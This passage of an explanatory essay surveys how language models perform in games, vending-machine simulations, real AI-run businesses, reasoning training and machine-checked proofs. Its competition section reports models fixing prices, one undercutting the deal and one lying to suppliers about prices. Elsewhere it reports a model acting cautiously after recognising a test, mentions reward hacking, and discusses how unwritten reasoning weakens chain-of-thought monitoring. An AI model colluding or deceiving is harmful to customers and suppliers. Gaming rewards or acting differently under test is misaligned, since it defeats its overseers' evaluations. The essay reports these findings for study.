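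In 2025 Duffy and colleagues released the software described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and larger models generally played better. Their opponents were other language models, so the results don't show whether any of them would match Cicero's record against people. Entering a current model in the same kind of anonymous league would test this directly.

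### Repeated games with later models

Simpler games make it easier to see what a model does wrong. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many two-player games in which each player has two options. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games where the players have to coordinate.

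In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player failed to cooperate once. Whether that is a mistake depends on the opponent, but GPT-4 behaved as if the same response suited every opponent. Suppose Ben cuts his price on day two by accident. If he otherwise copies Ana's last price, she earns $280 by forgiving him and $220 by charging the low price from then on. If he would never retaliate, charging the low price from then on earns her $360.

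The other game that Akata and colleagues studied closely, the Battle of the Sexes, involves two people who want to spend their evenings together but prefer different events. A fair solution is to alternate between the events. GPT-4 failed to alternate with a partner who did, but asking it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own changed its behaviour.

Some later models coordinated better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated game. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, mostly did not. Settling on the same event is easier than taking turns, so these results only partly address the earlier failure.

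Not all models played unforgivingly. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell over the rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, a sign of growing cooperation. However, both games appear in many textbooks, so a model may have learned the recommended strategy along with the rules.

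### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes a knockout format with seeding from test matches. The models received the position as text and played without help from a chess program. Chessdom reports that nothing checked their moves before they made them. OpenAI's o3 won, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 forfeited its games because it could not find legal moves.

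The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, which is the level of a casual player and far below an ordinary chess program. His guess was about a model from April 2025 and does not show how well the models of late 2026 play.

A knockout with a few games per round involves a lot of luck. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the company planned to base the official ranking on more than a hundred games between every pair of models.

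In early 2026 Game Arena added two games with hidden information, including Werewolf. Most players in Werewolf are villagers who do not know which of the others are werewolves. They discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone, while the werewolves pretend to be villagers. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) says the game tests skills including communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information. In January, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says they noticed when players' votes did not match their public claims, and used this to persuade teammates.

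The poker game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold cards the other cannot see and can bet any amount. Players have to estimate the opponent's hand from the betting and sometimes bet heavily on a weak hand of their own. Specialised programs beat professionals at it in 2017, so it was a new test for language models but not for AI in general.

Rankings from such contests have a limitation that more games cannot fix. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describes a system that continuously tests language models on ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and social games. It combines the results with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength:

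```
chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)
```

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of the time. The prediction is the same if their strengths are 3,000 and 1,000, so the numbers measure how far apart the models are, but not whether the best of them plays like a beginner or a champion. Including opponents of known skill, such as rated people or chess programs at fixed settings, would link the scale to known levels of play.

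Lanctot's system gives each game the same weight, so games with many quick matches do not dominate the ranking. It needs about 62% fewer matches because it concentrates on pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. It also profiles which skills each game tests, since a model could lead the overall ranking and still be weak at bluffing.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 has a proper human comparison but no opponent, so it tests planning and not strategic reasoning as a whole. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the goal and find a way to reach it.

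ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. It had originally used the second-best person's number of actions, but this was too strict because in one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number out of reach, however well someone played afterwards, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

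The next table combines the launch result reported by R&D World with later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Time of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 100% |

Part of this jump came from how ARC Prize connected the models to the games. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% with the first set-up and 99.9% with the second. At its low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. A model's low score in the standard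 set-up could therefore result more from losing its earlier reasoning than from poor planning.

When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the standard set-up, its notes recorded each game's rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. So, at least in small closed worlds, current models can explore efficiently and work out what their actions cause, both of which GPT-3 failed to do in 2022.

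This does not show that language models plan as well as skilled people, because ARC Prize did not choose its testers for their skill at puzzles. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same effect. People also cost much less, at about $13 per game plus a small bonus, while the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000.

### A year with a vending machine

Running a business requires both planning and dealing with people who have different interests. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested this with a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop of irrelevant messages, from which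 it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably did not cause them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the business harder to run. A model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. For a simulated year, it searches for suppliers, bargains by email, moves stock and handles complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or send different goods from those they promised, and reliable ones can go out of business. The run ends if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The model is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

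Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the following results for September 2026. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than Astra, another version of GPT-6.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year | Computing cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | – |
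| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | $476 |

The leading models now work steadily through the whole year with no sign of getting worse, so they have largely overcome the breakdowns of 2025. They differ mostly in how well they find suppliers and bargain.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra earned a quarter of that. But Andon Labs calculated the figure without having people play. The calculation assumes that a skilled person would use the first 60 days of sales to find the ideal mix of products, persuade suppliers to halve their prices, and then make $206 a day for the other 302 days. Someone who found the right mix or got the lower prices late would earn much less. The models clearly have room to improve, but nobody knows what an experienced shopkeeper would score.

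A low score can also have causes other than poor business sense. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November 2026. It recognised the test and recalled from a paper how the simulation set demand for each product. When a supplier closed down, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It may have been cautious because it believed it was being tested, in which case the score is a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real. Recalling the paper did not help it much, so contamination does not always raise a score.

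### When the machines compete

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition to the kiosk example. Several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored only on its own balance.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50. They started to coordinate prices once they knew they would be rivals on the same street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). When the others agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14. That cut its profit per bottle by only 1.5%, so a few extra customers would be enough to raise its total profit. The gain would end much sooner if the others noticed and cut their prices in return.

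In a September contest between newer models, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Sol's average balance was $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok. All three earned less than they had alone, by 27% for Sol, 12% for Opus 5.5 and 25% for Grok. Four games are too few to rank Opus 5.5 and Grok reliably.

Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number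 up.

These bluffs show that a model can take advantage of what a supplier doesn't know, which is part of strategic reasoning. They are weaker evidence of good strategy, because a real supplier might check the claim, warn others or go to court. They also weren't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most.

### From simulations to real businesses

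Several AI systems have also run real shops, with mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office, partly to see whether results from the simulation carried over. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run a vending business.

Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Mona a café lease in Stockholm, a budget and full authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that business was strong two weeks later, though some customers may have come because an AI ran the café. By contrast, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local newspaper's account of a shop with no customers, nothing useful for sale and mounting losses. It also reports that Wall Street Journal reporters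 talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock.

The most systematic real test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026. Three leading models each thought up and launched five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. They had bank accounts, web hosting, a browser and a way to take payments. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules barred the agents from sending unsolicited messages to potential customers and required them to deliver within 24 hours and offer something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

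| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, but a model that did nothing would have beaten it. Astra also applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Gemini 4 Neon asked people for less help but promised things it did not yet have.

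Claude Fable 5.2 came closest to running working businesses. It took in $698, mostly from energy reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly covered its costs of about $1,710, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

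The ranking favors cautious agents, and the test lasted only 77 hours. Few people who start a business are in profit that soon, and Andon Labs did not give human founders the same money and deadline for comparison. The test is good evidence that these agents could not make a quick profit on their own in early December 2026, but a poor guide to how they would compare with people over a year.

### Does skill in games carry over?

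Chess programs can do nothing but play chess, so their superhuman play never suggested that they could run a company. But the same language model can play Werewolf, read a contract and bargain with a supplier, and whatever it uses to spot a false claim in one setting may help in another. Some weaknesses have carried over too. The office shop of 2025 gave away money through poor pricing and bargaining, and skill at these still separates strong from weak results in the simulation.

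But models' rankings in simulations have not reliably matched their results with real businesses. Fable 5.2 came 12th in Vending-Bench 2 but then made 11 of the 12 sales in the test with real businesses. High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good results at work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

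One reason to expect a gap is that games have fixed rules, whereas a company may face a new law and a negotiator may discover that the real decision-maker is not in the room. Working out what the rules are and who is involved can be the hardest part. Astra's zero sales suggest a related problem, since it found a good way to limit its losses under the scoring rule but not a good way to run a business.

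Feedback is also much slower outside games. A model can play thousands of poker hands in a day and learn how each one ended. A government may wait ten years to find out whether a treaty worked, and it will never see what would have happened without it. Developers and researchers therefore have far fewer clear results for training and testing a model on diplomacy.

People who favour simulations can reply that armies and companies have long used them to train people, because simulations can reveal bad habits before they do any damage. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run fictional countries, and all five showed a tendency to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and their decisions had no real casualties, so the study cannot show how a current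 model would advise a real government. It does show that a simulation can give a reason for caution without being realistic enough to prove skill. If a model repeatedly starts needless wars in a war game, its users have a good reason not to trust it with a real crisis, even though winning would show only that it could beat that game's rules and players.

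## What had to be added to text prediction?

GPT-3 was only a text predictor. The models that now port large programs and solve unfamiliar puzzle games also started as text predictors, but their developers then let them work through problems in writing, trained them on problems with known answers and connected them to tools. The predictors themselves also improved a great deal over the same six years. New models usually combined several of these changes, so experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful than the models' scores alone for finding out which change mattered most.

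### Written reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. GPT-3 uses about 350 billion arithmetic operations per token, or two for each parameter, whether it is completing "once upon a" or beginning the answer to a multiplication problem.

Take 95 times 45, from a group of problems on which GPT-3 scored 29%. A model that has to answer at once must work out most of the product before it writes anything, in a single pass through the network. Written steps break the problem up:

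```
95 × 40 = 3,800
95 × 5 = 475
3,800 + 475 = 4,275
```

Each line is easier than the original problem. Once the model has written 3,800, that number is part of its input, so it can use the result without calculating it again. The extra tokens also give the model more computation, because each one brings another pass through the network. Both the stored results and the extra computation help with long chains of dependent steps. But errors still compound, and a mistake in the first line ruins the answer unless the model corrects it.

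The few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper mostly paired a question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working between the question and the answer. In one example, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces in part, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The working is that he started with 5 balls, the two cans contain 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

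Google's PaLM solved 57% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when its prompt included eight examples worked out step by step, and 18% when the examples gave only questions and answers. The previous record was 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model checking its answers. The same PaLM network took both tests, so the 39-point gain came entirely from the written steps. But Wei and colleagues found this benefit only in sufficiently large models, so written reasoning still depended on scale in 2022.

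### Learning from attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model would need to learn, and that a model trained only to imitate them can't do better than its examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. OpenAI was working on reasoning training earlier, and its chief scientist dates the first convincing results to mid-2023 (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). But DeepSeek is the better case to study because it published its method in detail.

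The training repeats a loop:

1. A program picks a problem that it can mark, such as a mathematics question with a number as its answer or a programming exercise with tests.
2. The model writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. The program compares each answer with the stored one, or runs the code. It does not judge the reasoning.
4. Training makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.

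DeepSeek went through this loop 10,400 times, with 32 problems each time. The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other 15:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

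DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work, often after writing "wait", though nobody had given it examples of this. Its score on the MMLU exam questions rose only from 87.1% before the training to 88.8%, so someone who followed only that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

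The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, was also trained on readable reasoning, writing and general questions. It solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 contest, while the average human participant solved about 41%. The contest took place after the model was trained, so contamination is unlikely to explain its skill.

Extra text helps mainly when each part builds on the last. On a collection of contest problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Having GPT-4o answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model that rereads its own work can correct an early mistake that separate attempts can all make.

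Reinforcement learning may have brought out skills that were already in the network. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model that predated the first public reasoning model and so could not have learned from one. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. The training can produce useful reasoning without another reasoning model to copy, though it still selects from what the network can already write.

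That selection also helps develop skill near the top of the human range. Text prediction rewards a model for matching what a person wrote, while this loop rewards any method that produces the right answer, including one nobody has used before.

### How a test makes an error repairable

DeepSeek-R1 had no calculator and could not run the code it wrote, so its gains came from reasoning alone. An agent can also get information from outside its own text. Suppose it misspells a variable name while writing a function for the clinic's booking system. GPT-3 would have carried on as if the function worked, but an agent runs it and gets back an error message with a line number. That message becomes part of the agent's input, so the most likely next step is to correct the line.

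Checks help more the earlier they come. Suppose an agent works on a project with ten stages, has a 90% chance of getting each stage right, and ruins the project if it makes an error in any of them. Suppose also that each new try is independent of the last.

| Available checks | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One perfect test at the end, with up to three tries at the whole project | 72% |
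| A perfect test after every stage, with up to three tries at each | 99% |
| A test after every stage that misses one error in five, with up to three tries at each | 80% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. Testing after each stage also saves work, because a failure means redoing one stage instead of ten. The last row resembles what happened with Bun, where the tests caught thousands of errors but missed some in places they did not cover.

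In practice, an agent's attempts at the same task are not fully independent. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks and succeeded every time on others of the same length. When an agent keeps failing, a detailed error message helps more than a bare "wrong" because the agent can change its approach instead of repeating it, though no message will help if the agent lacks the idea it needs.

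Longer memory helps a model stay consistent over a long task. Context windows are now far larger than GPT-3's, and an agent can also save notes to a file and read them days later. GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar puzzle games when the software kept its earlier reasoning. But an agent still has to judge which facts will matter later, such as a letter left in a piano stool in a novel, and include them in its notes.

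### Do better predictors still matter?

DeepSeek's network was a much stronger predictor than GPT-3 before reinforcement learning. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3. That training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate (6 × active parameters × tokens), roughly ten times GPT-3's total.

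The researchers had first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer but repetitive, and their contest scores did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. One possible reason is that the smaller models solved problems too rarely to learn from their attempts. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a thousand tries, that chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

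Size is only part of the explanation, because the small mathematics model that reached 22.3% also had 7 billion parameters. Its earlier training had concentrated on mathematics, so it may have started with enough successes to learn from. Small models can also learn from a larger model's reasoning, although the larger model has to be trained first. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on the same test through its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

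Researchers can isolate the predictor's contribution by having a model answer without writing any reasoning. Any reasoning then happens inside the network, so longer chains of thought can't explain an improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this unwritten reasoning improves as the perplexity of the underlying predictor falls. Perplexity is another way of expressing prediction loss. A loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning ability.

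Both works are mainly about safety. People supervise models partly by reading their written reasoning, which becomes less informative when a model can do more without it. The findings also support the enthusiasts of 2020 on one point, because lower prediction loss goes with greater reasoning ability as well as better imitation of style. They don't show that larger networks alone caused the improvement, since developers can also lower perplexity with better training text or a better model design.

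Some design changes give a network more computation per token. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. As with written reasoning, later computation can build on earlier results, but those results stay inside the network. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning beyond the effect of lower perplexity.

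The DeepSeek experiments are better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models. One network's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its size stayed the same, so better training methods can improve a fixed predictor a great deal. The same method failed on weaker predictors, so it was not enough by itself. Together, these results contradict both the view that scale alone produced the gains and the view that scale had stopped helping.

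### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking only the final answer to a contest problem is a limited test, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn the reward. A proof has no final number to compare. Every step has to follow from earlier ones, and one gap can invalidate fifty pages. OpenAI (2026) noted when announcing a result in geometry that a long argument works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end.

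Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step against the rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's opinion or patience. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant.

In early 2026 people still had to do much of the checking. OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems that specialists had solved but not published. In February, after feedback from experts, the company judged that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that by August an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten open problems and then written a Lean proof of each. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

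The geometry result, from May, concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. He conjectured that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model found arrangements with clearly faster growth by using algebraic number theory, a field few people had expected to be relevant. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system to search for proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the proof as the first by AI that would probably have appeared in the top mathematics journal if humans alone had produced it.

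On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The conjecture concerns waves that focus, as ripples do when they meet at the centre of a pond. It says, roughly, that very strong focusing can't last, so the waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their most focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

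These results meet three of the requirements for depth. The arguments are long, stay consistent throughout, and solve problems that leading specialists had failed to solve. They also weaken the idea that language models can only recombine routine steps, because the hard part of the unit distance proof was an original idea. None of GPT-3's tests could have shown whether a model was capable of such work.

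These proofs are weaker evidence of open-ended judgement. The unit distance problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI tested the model, so Erdős had already judged the question worth asking. The proofs can also be hard to learn from. One of OpenAI's 2026 results settled a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum particles play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct but calls the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". A month earlier, Yuen had given GPT-5.5 the same problem, and it had made little progress.

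OpenAI treats correctness and understanding as separate jobs. Its October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts as a form of raw research data, and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A proof can pass Lean's checks without anyone finding it illuminating, much as code could pass Bun's tests and still be unpleasant to maintain.

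### Does depth come first where answers can be checked?

Mathematics and software suggest the general hypothesis that language models become good at deep tasks first where a program can check the results. Checks would explain this pattern because they supply rewards for training, let an agent repair mistakes, and pick out the right answer when a model makes many attempts. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between its Mark Chen and the mathematician Terence Tao, Tao discussed how AI can help with lesser-known problems, especially when verification is strong. The two also noted that frontier research still depended on human judgement and careful choice of goals.

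Models may appear better at checkable tasks partly because success on them is easier to see. No one has run a blind test of whole novels, so models could be just as good at writing those. But this doesn't explain the cases in which people did judge the work and found it poor. METR's staff, for example, found no use for the AI tests that models designed in late 2026, although models of the same period did well on long checkable tasks.

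The hypothesis needs a qualification, because it also matters how quickly a result can be checked. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same network without the reasoning training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. A business's profit can be checked exactly, yet all 15 of the real businesses that agents launched in late 2026 lost money. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in the time it takes to learn whether one advertising campaign paid for itself.

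Being able to check results quickly also does not guarantee that a model will be good at a task. Checkmate is easy to verify, and chess programs had been superhuman for decades, but in 2025 one leading language model forfeited its chess games because it could not find legal moves. Quick checking makes intensive practice possible, but somebody still has to train the model on the task or something close to it.

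Fiction lacks such a check, so developers would need a substitute. For general requests, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a second model to score responses, using 66,000 pairs of responses that another AI model had compared. When this kind of reward was used for too long, the main model learned to raise its score without improving its answers, a problem known as reward hacking. They therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training. For writing, they relied mostly on examples that people had prepared or checked.

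Preference training raised DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, from 62.1% in the last intermediate version to 87.6% in the finished model. The score on the AIME math test barely changed. An AI model judges the answers on AlpacaEval, so the rise could mean that they became more useful to people, more appealing to AI judges, or both.

A substitute could work badly, as did the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested on short stories. It gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity. In DeepSeek's method, 16 stories with identical scores would all have an advantage of zero, so a model would learn nothing from them. Training on the judge's surprise ratings, which were almost unrelated to readers' ratings, would change the stories in arbitrary ways. Human readers would give better rewards, but one reader would need about 85 hours to read 16 attempts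 at one novel.

Skills learned on checkable tasks could still carry over to other tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) summarises research in which reinforcement learning on mathematics helped in other fields more than supervised fine-tuning did. It also cites work in which the benefits were uneven and rarer tasks needed more training data of their own. OpenAI has hoped for this kind of transfer. Scientific American (2025) reports that a three-person team trained a model to think for hours and write proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, partly so that it would learn to handle ambiguity and nuance.

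For fiction, the hypothesis predicts that consistency will improve before taste. A program can check whether a character's belief about where a key is matches what the character has seen, and research on long AI-generated stories has made its clearest progress on consistency problems like this. There is no similar check for whether a scene deserves its place in the book. For strategy, the hypothesis predicts fast progress in games and simulations that end within minutes, and slower progress in diplomacy, where feedback is late and unclear.

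If a model trained on ordinary text prediction, and then only on mathematics and code, wrote excellent novels, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. It seems more likely that the extra training would help with only some parts of novel writing. Keeping track of Ruth's hidden letter through 30 chapters is somewhat like keeping track of a variable through a large program, so practice at one could help with the other. But deciding how much of the letter readers should remember by chapter 30 has no obvious counterpart in code.
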